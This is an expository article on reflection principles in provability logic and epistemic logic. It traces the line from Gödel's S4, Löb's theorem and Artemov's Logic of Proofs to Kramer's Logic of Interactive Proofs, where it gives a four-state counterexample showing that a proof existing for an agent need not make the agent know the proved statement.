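# Why provability does not imply knowledge among communicating agents: the reflection principle for one reasoner and for many

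## Proof, truth and two kinds of knowledge

In logic, a reflection principle has the form "if there is a proof of F, then F is true". Such principles arise whenever a formal system can express statements about its own proofs. For a single reasoner who has every proof in question, they can look too obvious to state. With several agents (people or machines that exchange messages), one agent may have a proof that another lacks, so what follows from the existence of a proof depends on what counts as a proof and on who has it. The subject lies between provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, and epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. It also uses ideas from cryptography when agents sign or encrypt their messages.

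Suppose a source draws a long random number n and sends it to agent a, but sends nothing to agent b. Let S be the statement "a or b has received n". S is true, and n itself is a proof of S in a loose but useful sense, because n is too long to guess and so an agent can have it only by receiving it. Agent a has this proof and so knows S. Agent b does not have it, and as far as b can tell, the source may never have sent anything.

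Ordinary speech does not distinguish four claims here: that a proof exists, that an agent has the proof, that the agent knows the proved statement, and that the statement is true. All four hold for a. For b, the proof exists and S is true, but b neither has the proof nor knows that S. A bystander who watched the delivery would know that S without having n. Kramer (2018), in *A Logic of Interactive Proofs*, uses such an observer to separate knowledge from proof. Someone who saw a message arrive may know that it arrived but have nothing that would convince an absent judge.

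### Having a message and knowing that something is so

English uses "know" for both things and facts. A person can know a password and also know that it has expired. Kramer writes a k M for "agent a knows the message M", which he calls individual knowledge, and K_a φ for "agent a knows that φ", which he calls propositional knowledge. "Having a message" is a plainer name for individual knowledge and is harder to confuse with propositional knowledge.

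In Kramer's system, an agent can have messages it never received. It starts with its own name and whatever messages have reached it. It can join two messages into a pair, split a pair, add its own signature to a message, and read both the content and the signer's name from a signed message. The agent has everything it can build by these steps. If one adds encryption, an agent can get the plaintext from a ciphertext only if it also has the key, since no rule allows guessing. The time needed to work out whether an agent can build a given message from a finite stock grows only polynomially with the size of the stock and the message.

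Having a message is different from knowing what something is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is the founding text of modern epistemic logic, analysed knowing what something is by putting a quantifier in front of "knows that". On this analysis, Bob knows what the password is if there is some string x such that Bob knows that x is the password. A weaker claim is that Bob knows that some string is the password, which anyone who has seen the login page knows. Neither claim is equivalent to Bob having the string. He may have it in a list of a thousand strings without knowing which one is the password.

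### The state model

Epistemic logicians describe precisely what an agent knows by using a model made of states, also known as possible worlds. Each state specifies every fact relevant to the problem. In Kramer's models, a state is a history of which agent has received which message, and an agent cannot tell two states apart when it has the same messages in both. If n is the only message, ignoring the order and repetition of deliveries leaves four states.

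| State | Is S true? | a cannot tell it from | b cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither has n | no | only b has n | only a has n |
| only a has n (actual) | yes | both have n | neither has n |
| only b has n | yes | neither has n | both have n |
| both have n | yes | only a has n | only b has n |

Each agent also fails, trivially, to tell any state from itself. The definition of knowledge is then short: K_a φ is true in a state s if φ is true in every state that a cannot tell apart from s. In symbols, with ≡_a for "a cannot tell apart" and ⊨ for "is true in",

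s ⊨ K_a φ if and only if s′ ⊨ φ for every s′ with s ≡_a s′.

In the actual state, a has to consider two possibilities, that only a has n and that both agents have it. S is true in both, so a knows that S. Agent b has to consider the actual state and the one in which neither agent has n. S is false in the second, so b does not know that S. By the same reasoning, a does not know whether b has n. Agent b does know that b lacks n, although b has never seen the number and could not write it down. Whoever builds the model writes the formula containing n, and b need not be able to produce it.

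The definition makes K_a φ → φ hold for every agent a, however careless or dishonest. For a to know φ, φ must be true in every state that a cannot distinguish from the actual one, and these always include the actual state itself. Logicians represent belief with models in which an agent can mistakenly rule out the actual state and so be certain of something false.

Requiring truth in every state the agent cannot exclude is a demanding standard for knowledge, but it leaves out the justification that many philosophers also want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* points out that knowledge was traditionally defined as justified true belief, and that the state model represents the belief and the truth but not the justification. The table shows that a knows S, but nothing in it represents a's reason for believing S.

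When there is more than one agent, agents can also know things about what the others know. A statement is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the state model, this means that the statement is true in every state reachable from the actual state by any number of steps, where each step leads to a state that some member of the group cannot tell from the previous one.

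Suppose the source also sends n to b privately. Both agents then know that S, but S is not common knowledge, because a cannot rule out that only a has n, and if only a had it, b could not rule out that neither agent did. An open announcement would make S common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge.

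### Logical omniscience

The state model has a well-known defect. If a statement is true in all states, it is true in all the states that agent a cannot tell apart from the actual one, so a knows it, whatever a has received or worked out. Agents in the model also know every logical consequence of what they know, which is called logical omniscience. Hintikka saw from the start that this does not fit the ordinary meaning of "know", because someone who knows that p, he wrote, "may fail to see that p entails q".

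This does not mean that agents know every truth. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella give a rule for the standard model that allows one to pass from φ to K_a φ only where φ holds in all states. The formula φ → K_a φ is a much stronger claim, and it fails in the table, where S is true in the actual state but b does not know it. But theorems of mathematics do hold in all states, provided that the model keeps mathematics fixed while the messages vary. Such a model therefore cannot describe a student who has learned the axioms but has not yet found the proof of a theorem. Nor can it describe an eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number, one of Halpern and Pucella's examples of why the defect matters in computer security. If p divides N, it does so in every state, so the eavesdropper "knows" that p divides N. The eavesdropper may still not have p as a message, and would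 then have one kind of knowledge without the other.

In the standard models, omniscience extends to groups. The Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* shows this by induction. If every agent knows a given tautology in every state, then every agent also knows that every agent knows it, and so on. All tautologies are therefore common knowledge.

Halpern and Pucella review four ways to avoid the problem. One can list the sentences that an agent knows. One can require both that a sentence be true in all the states the agent considers possible and that the agent be aware of it. One can give the agent an algorithm and count a sentence as known only if the algorithm answers "yes". Or one can let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail. Each approach can represent the ignorant student. But Halpern and Pucella show that, in their most permissive versions, the approaches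 validate no law specific to knowledge, and K_a φ → φ also fails unless one adds a condition to restore it. There is no agreement on how many of these laws to keep, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) still treats the problem as one of balancing idealisation against the abilities of the agents one wants to model.

Kramer accepts the idealisation. His agents know everything that holds in all states, and any message counts as a proof of any such truth. They need to tell each other only local truths, which hold in some states and fail in others, and S is one of these. Agents in his logic are therefore ignorant only of events. For example, b does not know that S because n never reached b. His models cannot describe the more familiar case in which a theorem is provable but unknown because nobody has yet thought of the proof.

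### Three forms of reflection

In justification logics, t:F means that t is a proof of F, or more generally a reason for F. In provability logic, Prov(F) means "there is a p such that p is a proof of F". Kramer writes M :_a φ for "M is a proof of φ for agent a", meaning that having M would make agent a know that φ. Each notation has its own form of the reflection principle.

| Form | In symbols | In words |
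|---|---|---|
| Explicit reflection | t:F → F | If t is a proof of F, then F. |
| Existential reflection | Prov(F) → F | If some proof of F exists, then F. |
| Conditional reflection | (M :_a φ) → (a k M → φ) | If M is a proof of φ for agent a, and a has M, then φ. |

Explicit reflection concerns a specific, named proof, and is an axiom of Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs. Existential reflection drops the name and requires only that a proof exists. Inside a formal theory this difference matters a good deal, even though any proof that exists is some particular proof. Conditional reflection, which Kramer calls "epistemic truthfulness", keeps the name and also requires that the agent has the proof.

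In the example, n is a proof of S for both a and b, because it would make either of them know that S. Conditional reflection yields S when applied to a, who has n, but yields nothing when applied to b, who lacks n, even though S is true.

Each of the three principles concludes only that a statement is true, not that anyone knows it. The claim that provability implies knowledge would be Prov(F) → K_a F, or its counterpart in one of the other notations. This claim is stronger than the matching reflection principle. Because K_a F → F always holds, if provable statements are known to a, they are also true. A counterexample to reflection therefore also refutes the claim about knowledge. However, the claim about knowledge can fail where reflection holds. In the actual state of the example, there is a proof of S and S is true, but b does not know S.

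### Sound and derivable

Two different objections to a reflection principle are that it is sometimes false and that some formal system does not yield it. A principle is sound if it is true in every state of every model under consideration. It is derivable in a system if it follows from the system's axioms by the system's rules in finitely many steps.

The principle K_a φ → φ shows how a principle can be sound without being derivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic describes a minimal system with only the laws of propositional logic, the axiom K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ), and two rules. The first rule lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and the second lets us infer K_a φ when φ is a theorem. Everything derivable in this system is true in all state models, including those in which agents make mistakes. Suppose a model has two states, u and v, where p is false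 in u and true in v, and the agent considers only v possible whichever state is actual. In u, the agent meets the definition of K_a p although p is false, so the minimal system cannot derive K_a p → p. The principle is still sound for models in which every state is indistinguishable from itself, so we can safely add it as an axiom when reasoning about those models.

Existential reflection for Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, is in a similar position. If the axioms are true of the numbers, then so is everything they prove, and every instance of Prov(F) → F is true. But theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that the system cannot derive all of these instances. *What Are Justification Logics?* singles out the underivable instance where F is a plain falsehood, which amounts to the statement that arithmetic is consistent.

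Kramer objects that explicit reflection can be false, and gives a counterexample that depends on agents holding different proofs and on his reading of "t is a proof of F". Under that reading, adding the principle as an axiom would make the system derive falsehoods, so he weakens it by requiring that the agent have the proof.

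## A single reasoner: Peano arithmetic and the Logic of Proofs

### Gödel's 1933 proposal

In 1933 Kurt Gödel treated "it is provable that" as a logical operator, now written □, and proposed laws for it. He added three axioms and a rule to classical propositional logic.

| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| □(F → G) → (□F → □G) | If an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is its consequent. |
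| □F → F | If F is provable, then F. |
| □F → □□F | If F is provable, then it is provable that F is provable. |
| From F, infer □F | Every theorem is provable. |

Logicians know this system as S4. Gödel wanted to explain intuitionistic logic, the logic of mathematicians who follow L. E. J. Brouwer in holding that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. They do not accept "p or not p" as a general law, because there may be no proof either way. *On Two Models of Provability* (Artemov, 2007) describes Gödel's method, which is to put □ in front of every part of a formula and then check whether S4 derives the result. The formula "p or not p" becomes □(□p ∨ □¬□p), which S4 does not derive. Gödel showed that S4 derives the translation of every theorem of intuitionistic logic, and J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski later proved the converse.

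The translation explains intuitionistic logic only if □ has a definite meaning. An obvious candidate is provability in Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for every formula. Gödel had shown how to assign a code number to each formula and derivation. PA therefore has a formula Proof(x, F) expressing that the number x codes a derivation of F, which can be checked by calculation. Prov(F) abbreviates ∃x Proof(x, F).

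If □F means Prov(F), the axiom □F → F is existential reflection, which is true for PA. The trouble comes when one applies the rule to this axiom. Let F be the sentence 0=1. PA refutes 0=1, so within PA the instance Prov(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to ¬Prov(0=1). This is the usual formal statement that PA is consistent, or Con(PA) for short. S4 has the instance as an axiom, and the rule then yields

□(□(0=1) → 0=1),

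which on the arithmetical reading means that PA proves Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, PA does not prove Con(PA) unless PA is inconsistent. S4 therefore has a theorem that is false on this reading. Gödel pointed out the conflict himself, and his calculus was left without an exact interpretation.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that PA derives Prov(F) → F only when it derives F, so the instance for 0=1 is one of many that PA cannot derive. His proof uses three facts about Prov, called the derivability conditions.

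- D1: If PA derives F, then PA derives Prov(F).
- D2: PA derives Prov(F → G) → (Prov(F) → Prov(G)).
- D3: PA derives Prov(F) → Prov(Prov(F)).

D1 holds because any actual derivation of F has a code n, and PA can prove Proof(n, F) by calculation. D2 holds because joining a derivation of F → G to a derivation of F and adding G as a last line gives a derivation of G. D3 is proved by carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA.

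The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. For any sentence F, Gödel's fixed-point lemma gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then F". Now assume that PA proves Prov(F) → F.

| Step | PA derives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (Prov(L) → F) | choice of L |
| 2 | Prov(L → (Prov(L) → F)) | step 1 and D1 |
| 3 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → F) | step 2 and D2 |
| 4 | Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(F)) | step 3 and D2 |
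| 5 | Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)) | D3 |
| 6 | Prov(L) → Prov(F) | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Prov(L) → F | step 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | L | steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | Prov(L) | step 8 and D1 |
| 10 | F | steps 7 and 9 |

The second incompleteness theorem is the case where F is 0=1. If PA derived Con(PA), it would derive Prov(0=1) → 0=1, and by Löb's theorem it would derive 0=1.

PA also cannot derive reflection for some true sentences. One example is Con(PA). PA does not prove Con(PA), so Prov(Con(PA)) is false and the implication Prov(Con(PA)) → Con(PA) is trivially true. But PA cannot derive this implication, since otherwise it would derive Con(PA). Adding Con(PA) as an axiom settles this case, but the stronger system cannot derive its own consistency statement either.

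In 1976, Robert Solovay worked out exactly which laws Prov obeys. The laws that PA can derive are those of the system GL, which replaces Gödel's axiom □F → F with Löb's principle □(□F → F) → □F. The laws that are true, whether or not PA can derive them, form a larger system that adds only □F → F to the theorems of GL and drops the rule from F to □F. With that rule, the system would again prove the false theorem about consistency. Existential reflection is thus a true law of provability in PA.

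One could also restore the axiom by defining □F as "F is true and provable", or F ∧ Prov(F), which makes □F → F trivial. Artemov notes that this reading gives an exact embedding of intuitionistic logic, but objects that it defeats Gödel's purpose. An intuitionist wants to explain truth by proof, and this definition includes truth as a separate condition.

### Why a named proof escapes

In arithmetic, explicit reflection has the form Proof(n, F) → F for a particular number n, and PA proves every instance. A finite calculation determines whether n codes a derivation of F.

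PA derives Proof(n, F) → F whether or not n codes a derivation of F. If it does, PA derives F, and the implication follows from its consequent. If it does not, PA derives ¬Proof(n, F), because PA derives the correct result of any calculation that checks whether a number codes a derivation of a given formula. The implication then follows from the negation of its antecedent.

According to Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed this in 1938, but the lecture in which he used it was not published until 1995. Artemov and Tyko Strassen found the result independently in 1992.

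It may seem odd that PA can derive Proof(n, F) → F for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and yet not derive Prov(F) → F. Since F does not mention x, the formula ∃x Proof(x, F) → F is equivalent to

∀x (Proof(x, F) → F).

Existential reflection is therefore a single generalisation over all the explicit instances. The two-case argument gives a separate derivation for each n, but a derivation in PA is finite, so it cannot contain all of them. PA's axioms have models with extra elements that are larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models Con(PA) is false, because an extra element c satisfies Proof(c, 0=1). No real derivation corresponds to c, but the axioms do not exclude it. Con(PA) is therefore not derivable in PA, since a sentence that is false in some model of the axioms cannot be derived from them. Explicit reflection avoids the problem because n is always an ordinary number.

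PA can even prove that all the explicit instances are provable. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) states this result, which goes back to Solomon Feferman, as a single theorem: for every x and every sentence F, Prov(Proof(x, F) → F). Removing the outer Prov would again require existential reflection.

The two-case argument doesn't assume that PA's axioms are true, so it also works for theories with false axioms. Let T be PA together with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, T is consistent if PA is. Let k be the code of the one-line derivation of the new axiom. T derives "if k codes a T-derivation of ¬Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA)", because it derives the consequent. But this implication is false, since k does code such a derivation and PA is consistent. T therefore derives every instance of its explicit reflection, including some that are false. For PA, explicit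 reflection is both derivable and true, but its truth depends on the truth of PA's axioms, as does the truth of existential reflection.

### The dispute over consistency

Explicit reflection has a part in a current dispute about whether PA can prove its own consistency after all. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, goes back to David Hilbert, for whom consistency was a series of statements, one for each derivation D, to the effect that D contains no contradiction. Artemov proposes to prove such a series with what he calls a selector proof. This consists of a program s that computes, for each n, the code of a PA-derivation of the nth statement F_n, together with one PA-derivation showing that the program always succeeds:

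∀x Proof(s(x), F_x).

To derive an individual statement F_n from this, we substitute a particular n. The program's output s(n) is then a specific number, PA derives Proof(s(n), F_n), and explicit reflection gives F_n. The same step from ∀x Prov(F_x) alone would require existential reflection, which PA lacks.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) gives a selector proof for the series "n does not code a derivation of 0=1". Given a derivation, the program finds a bound on the complexity of its formulas and defines truth for formulas up to that bound. PA can then show, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true under this definition and that 0=1 is not. Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency, and that Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof of the single sentence ∀x ¬Proof(x, 0=1).

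Artemov accepts the second incompleteness theorem, and the mathematics is not in doubt. The question is whether a selector proof is a proof of consistency. A critic can reply that the PA-derivation establishes only that for every n there is a PA-proof that n is harmless. To conclude that every n is harmless, one has to trust all of those proofs at once, and PA cannot supply that kind of reflection.

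The statement ¬Proof(n, 0=1) is equivalent to Proof(n, 0=1) → 0=1, so the series that Artemov proves is explicit reflection for 0=1. The two-case argument therefore yields a selector proof immediately, and it would do so even for an inconsistent system. Artemov describes this shortcut and rejects it as "gerrymandered". He also requires an informal proof of consistency with real content, which the selector proof then formalises. He answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that the usual reading of Con(PA) also depends on an informal judgement about what a formula expresses.

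Gadsby takes no side, but proves that if each instance of F(x) can be settled by calculation, PA has a selector proof of the series exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → ∀x F(x). When the series is consistency itself, this condition becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA), which PA proves trivially. The existence of a selector proof is therefore no evidence that PA is consistent, and Artemov's case has to rest on the informal argument. Explicit reflection lets one use each proof that the program produces, but it gives no general guarantee for all of them.

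### The Logic of Proofs

The proof of Gödel's theorem already contains the operations that make explicit reflection useful. Artemov (1998) points out in *Explicit Provability* that proving D2 and D3 involves constructing computable functions on the codes of derivations. One function takes a derivation of F → G and a derivation of F and returns a derivation of G. Another takes a derivation d of F and returns a derivation of the statement that d is a derivation of F. Logicians then discard this information and record only that some derivation exists, while Artemov's Logic of Proofs (LP) keeps it.

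LP replaces □ with terms that stand for proofs. The simplest terms are variables x, y, z for arbitrary proofs and constants a, b, c for proofs of axioms. Three operations build further terms from these.

| Operation | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G) | If s proves F → G and t proves F, then s·t proves G. |
| Sum | s:F → (s+t):F and t:F → (s+t):F | Whatever s or t proves, s+t proves. |
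| Proof checker | t:F → !t:(t:F) | If t proves F, then !t proves that t proves F. |

The remaining axioms are explicit reflection, t:F → F, and those of classical propositional logic. One may infer G from F and F → G. The constant rule lets one write c:A for any axiom A and constant c, so that c names a proof of A that is not analysed further.

A short inference shows how terms record reasoning. If x is a proof of A and y is a proof of B, we can derive A ∧ B by applying the propositional axiom A → (B → A ∧ B) first to A and then to B. Artemov gives the corresponding derivation in LP.

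| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c:(A → (B → A ∧ B)) | constant rule |
| 2 | x:A → (c·x):(B → A ∧ B) | step 1 and application |
| 3 | x:A → (y:B → ((c·x)·y):(A ∧ B)) | step 2 and application |

The term (c·x)·y records the two inferences. The inner product c·x is the step that uses A, and the outer product is the step that uses B. Given x:A and y:B, explicit reflection then yields A ∧ B itself. The same method converts a derivation of any theorem F of LP, line by line, into a term p such that LP derives p:F.

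Sum is needed when at least one of two terms proves a formula but it is unclear which. Suppose that x proves A or y proves B, and we want a proof of A ∨ B. Let a and b be constants for the axioms A → A ∨ B and B → A ∨ B. Then a·x proves A ∨ B if x proves A, and b·y proves it if y proves B, so a·x + b·y proves it in either case.

### LP and arithmetic

To interpret LP in arithmetic, Artemov replaces each propositional letter with a sentence of PA and each variable or constant with a number. The operations become computable functions on these numbers, and t:F becomes the sentence that the number for t codes a proof of the sentence for F. A derivation counts as a proof of every line in it, so + can be the operation of writing one derivation after another, since the combined derivation proves everything that either part proves.

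LP is sound for arithmetic. Every theorem of LP becomes a theorem of PA under all such interpretations, provided that whenever the LP derivation uses c:A for a constant c, the number for c codes a proof of the sentence for A. The axioms for application, sum and the proof checker hold by the choice of functions, and explicit reflection holds by the two-case argument.

Conversely, if a formula is not derivable in LP with a given choice of constants, some permitted interpretation turns it into a sentence that PA does not derive. Artemov adds that the theorem still holds if one replaces "PA derives" by "is true of the natural numbers". A single system therefore captures both the derivable and the true laws of explicit proofs, whereas Solovay needed two systems for existential provability, one for the derivable laws and a larger one, which adds reflection, for the true laws.

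LP also gives Gödel's calculus the meaning it lacked. Replacing every term in an LP theorem with □ produces a theorem of S4. Artemov proved that every theorem of S4 arises this way, and gave an algorithm that finds suitable terms from a derivation in S4. His *Explicit provability and constructive semantics* (2001) presents this as the solution to the problem Gödel left open in 1933.

The formula that caused the trouble, □(□(0=1) → 0=1), corresponds in LP to

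c:(x:(0=1) → 0=1).

The two boxes now stand for two different proofs. In arithmetic, the formula means that c proves that one particular number x does not code a proof of 0=1. PA has such a proof for each particular number. S4 used the same sign for both boxes. When that sign is read as "some proof exists", the inner box covers all numbers at once, so the S4 formula means that PA proves Con(PA).

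### Models with evidence

LP can also be interpreted outside arithmetic. *The logic of proofs, semantically* (Fitting, 2005) treats it as a logic of explicit knowledge and, building on earlier work by Alexey Mkrtychev, gives it a semantics based on possible states. A model has a set of states, a relation R between them, and an evidence function E. The relation uRv means that v is possible as far as one can tell at u. The set E(u, t) contains the formulas for which t is possible evidence at u. *Logics with Explicit Evidence* (Fitting, 2005) describes possible evidence as relevant to a formula but no guarantee of its truth.

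The clause for proofs is

u ⊨ t:F if and only if F is in E(u, t), and v ⊨ F for every v with uRv.

A term therefore proves F at u if it is relevant to F and F is true in every state possible from u. E must respect the operations. For example, if F → G is in E(u, s) and F is in E(u, t), then G must be in E(u, s·t). Evidence must also persist, meaning that if uRv, then E(u, t) is contained in E(v, t).

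For LP, the relation R must be transitive and reflexive. Reflexive means that uRu for every state u. This makes explicit reflection sound for the same reason that K_a φ → φ holds in the state model. If t:F is true at u, then F is true in every state possible from u, including u.

This argument does not depend on the evidence function. If E(u, t) contains a formula F that is false at u, then t is possible evidence for F, but t:F is false at u, so t:F → F is true. Without reflexivity, the two-state model that refuted K_a p → p also refutes explicit reflection. If t is possible evidence for p at u, then t:p is true at u although p is false. *A Note on Some Explicit Modal Logics*, by Pacuit, studies logics whose accessibility relations need not be reflexive. One of them weakens reflection to t:⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, so a term may be a reason for a false formula but not for a contradiction.

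The evidence function helps address logical omniscience. A formula F can be true in every possible state while a term t is irrelevant to it, so t:F can fail even when F is a logical truth. To assert knowledge of F in LP, one must produce a term, and a long derivation usually requires a long term.

Kramer criticises this semantics because the conditions on E largely restate the axioms of LP in the language of sets and do not explain what it means for t to prove F. The criticism is fair for these models, but in arithmetic t:F has a meaning independent of LP, since the rules of PA determine whether a number codes a derivation.

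### What these results assume

Both interpretations use a single set of proofs. The formula t:F does not specify which person or machine has t, and the operations can combine any two terms. Suppose that Alice has a proof s of F → G and Bob has a proof t of F. LP yields (s·t):G, although neither of them can construct s·t until one sends a proof to the other. A logic of proofs for two agents therefore has to specify who may combine which proofs, a question that does not arise with one reasoner.

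For derivations in PA, not naming an agent matters little even when there are several reasoners, if they have unlimited time. Anyone who knows the axioms can list all derivations in order of their codes and will eventually reach a proof of any provable F. Each reasoner can also check the proof without relying on whoever found it first. But agent b can neither derive from axioms nor guess the random number n that the source sent to agent a.

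The sentences of arithmetic also keep their truth values whatever anyone learns. If a number codes a derivation of F, it always does, and F is always a theorem. But "a or b has received n" is false before the source sends n and true afterwards. The two-case argument relied on the fact that if n is a proof of F, then F follows from axioms that hold in every state. Under Kramer's definition, the random number n is a proof of "a or b has received n" even in the state where neither agent has received anything, and that sentence is not a theorem.

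## An agent that lacks the proof: the counterexample in the Logic of Interactive Proofs

Agent b can have n only if someone sends it. Kramer designed the Logic of Interactive Proofs (LiP) for agents like b. As in the Logic of Proofs (LP), its formulas contain names for proofs, but LiP's proofs are messages, which one agent can have while another does not.

### Messages

LiP starts from a finite set of agents. The simplest messages are the agents' names and whatever data an application needs, such as random numbers. Other messages are built from these as pairs (M, M′) or signed messages {M}_a, where {M}_a is M with the signature of a. Kramer also adds two constants for each agent for use in a theory of computation, but they aren't needed here. Four axioms determine which messages an agent can build.

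| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| a k a | An agent has its own name. |
| a k M → a k {M}_a | An agent can sign whatever it has. |
| a k {M}_b → a k (M, b) | An agent can read the content of a signed message and the signer's name. |
| (a k M ∧ a k M′) ↔ a k (M, M′) | An agent can join and split pairs. |

Kramer deliberately leaves out the axiom a k M → a k (M, M′). With that axiom, an agent that had any message could pair it with an arbitrary M′ and then split the pair to get M′. Every agent could therefore guess every secret.

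### A proof as a message that would bring knowledge

Let D_a(s) be the set of messages that a can build in state s. The formula a k M is true in s when D_a(s) contains M, and a cannot tell s from s′ when D_a(s) = D_a(s′). Call s′ richer than s for a if D_a(s′) contains everything in D_a(s). On this usage each state counts as richer than itself, and the comparison places no condition on what the other agents have. The definition of a proof is then:

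s ⊨ M :_a φ if and only if, for every s′ richer than s for a, if s′ ⊨ a k M then s′ ⊨ K_a φ.

M is a proof of φ for a if a would know φ once it had M, whatever else it had learned in the meantime. A state is accessible from s, for the message M and the agent a, if in that state a has both M and everything it has in s. Equivalently, then, M :_a φ is true in s exactly when φ is true in every accessible state. This is because a knows φ in an accessible state s′ only if φ is true in every state that a cannot tell from s′, and those states are also accessible from s.

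Whether a message is a proof can depend on the state. For example, if b already has a random number m₁, then a second random number m₂ is a proof for b of the statement "b has both numbers". If b has neither, m₂ is not a proof, because b could receive m₂ and still lack m₁. In arithmetic, by contrast, whether a number codes a derivation of F never changes.

A superscript names a community that reviews the proof. For M :_a^C φ, the states to check include not just those richer for a, but all those reachable by a series of steps, each leading to a state richer for a or for some member of C. Suppose b has m₁ and that a, who does not know this, belongs to the community. As far as a can tell, b may have nothing, so m₂ no longer counts as a proof that b has both. Kramer reads the superscript to mean that the members have common knowledge that M would convince a, though they need not have M themselves.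 Where no superscript appears below, the community is empty.

The clause about richer states makes proofs permanent, so b can know things for which it could never have a proof. For example, while b lacks n, b knows that it lacks n, but no message proves this to b because b could always receive n later. Kramer also defines an "instant" proof, for which only the states where a has gained M and nothing more matter. Under this definition, an agent's own name is a proof, for that agent, of exactly what it currently knows. Kramer has in mind uses such as a signed log file, which can show a judge that a machine has behaved correctly so far but not that it will continue to. The counterexample below works for either definition.

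### The counterexample in four states

The model with agents a and b and the single number n has four states: neither has n, only a has it, only b has it, or both do. Consider n as a proof for b. Whichever state is actual, the accessible states are those in which b has n, namely "only b has n" and "both have n". The formula b k n is true in both of these, so

n :_b (b k n)

is true in all four states. This is hardly surprising, since an agent that receives n will know that it has n. But b k n itself is false in two states, "neither has n" and "only a has n". In those two states the instance of explicit reflection

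(n :_b (b k n)) → b k n

has a true antecedent and a false consequent.

In Kramer's general form, M :_a (a k M) is true for every message M and every agent a, but a k M is not. An agent's name works as well as a secret number. In a society of two agents, a and b, the name "b" is itself a message, and a may not have received it. In that case the name still proves to a that a has it, even though a does not.

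### To whom the proof is addressed

In the state where only agent a has n, the proof exists and a could send it to b at any time, but the statement "b has n" is false. Agent a's having a proof can still guarantee something, as the following comparison shows.

| Statement | Does n prove it to a? | Does n prove it to b? | Is it true when only a has n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a has n | yes | no | yes |
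| b has n | no | yes | no |
| a or b has n | yes | yes | yes |

Everything that n proves to a is true, because a has n, but what n proves to b may be false. The disjunction in the last row is true, but only because n also proves it to a. If neither agent had n, the disjunction would be false and n would still prove it to both of them. Proving something to an agent therefore guarantees that it is true only if that same agent has the message.

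Kramer makes the same point with quantifiers over messages. The formula

∃m (a k m ∧ m :_b φ)

means that a has some proof, addressed to b, of φ. It does not imply φ, since in the state where only a has n it is true of "b has n". If one agent plays both parts, the formula becomes

∃m (b k m ∧ m :_b φ),

and this does imply φ. Suppose that M is a message of the required kind. Then M would make b know φ if b had it, and b does have it, so b knows φ and φ is true. Kramer shows that this second notion, which he calls epistemic provability, obeys all the laws of Gödel's 1933 calculus S4. For instance, if b has a proof M of φ, then b can sign M, and the signed message proves to b that b has a proof of φ. Gödel's axiom □F → F thus holds when □F means "b has a proof of F".

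Epistemic provability also implies knowledge. Dropping b k m from the formula removes both guarantees, because the remaining condition, "some message is a proof of φ for b", holds when φ is "b has n", even if neither agent has received anything. Existential reflection is false for messages, whereas in Peano arithmetic it was true but not derivable.

### Conditional reflection

Besides propositional logic and the axioms about messages, LiP has five axioms about proofs.

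| Name | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | M :_a (φ → ψ) → (M :_a φ → M :_a ψ) | If M proves an implication and its antecedent to a, it proves the consequent to a. |
| Conditional reflection | (M :_a φ) → (a k M → φ) | If M proves φ to a, and a has M, then φ. |
| Consistency | (M :_a φ) → ¬(M :_a ¬φ) | No message proves both a statement and its negation to the same agent. |
| Peer review | (M :_a^C φ) → {M}_a :_b^{C∪{a}} (a k M ∧ M :_a^C φ), for each b in C∪{a} | If M proves φ to a, then M signed by a proves to each reviewer that a has M and that M proves φ to a. |
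| Group decomposition | (M :_a^{C∪C′} φ) → M :_a^C φ | A proof for a community is a proof for any part of it. |

The logic has three rules. The first is modus ponens. The second allows inferring M :_a φ from any theorem φ, for any message M. The third allows inferring (M′ :_a φ) → (M :_a φ) when a k M → a k M′ is a theorem. So if a has M′ whenever a has M, then M proves to a everything that M′ does.

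Conditional reflection holds because, in these models, a state s is accessible from itself whenever agent a has M in s. The definition of "accessible" requires a to have M and everything it has in s, and s meets both requirements. So if a has M in s and M :_a φ is true there, φ is true in every state accessible from s, including s itself.

If a lacks M, the argument fails at the first step because s is not accessible from itself. When only a has n, the states accessible for b are the two in which b has n, and the actual state is not one of them. What n proves to b is true in those two states but may be false in the actual one. In Fitting's models for LP, every state is accessible from itself unconditionally, so explicit reflection also holds unconditionally.

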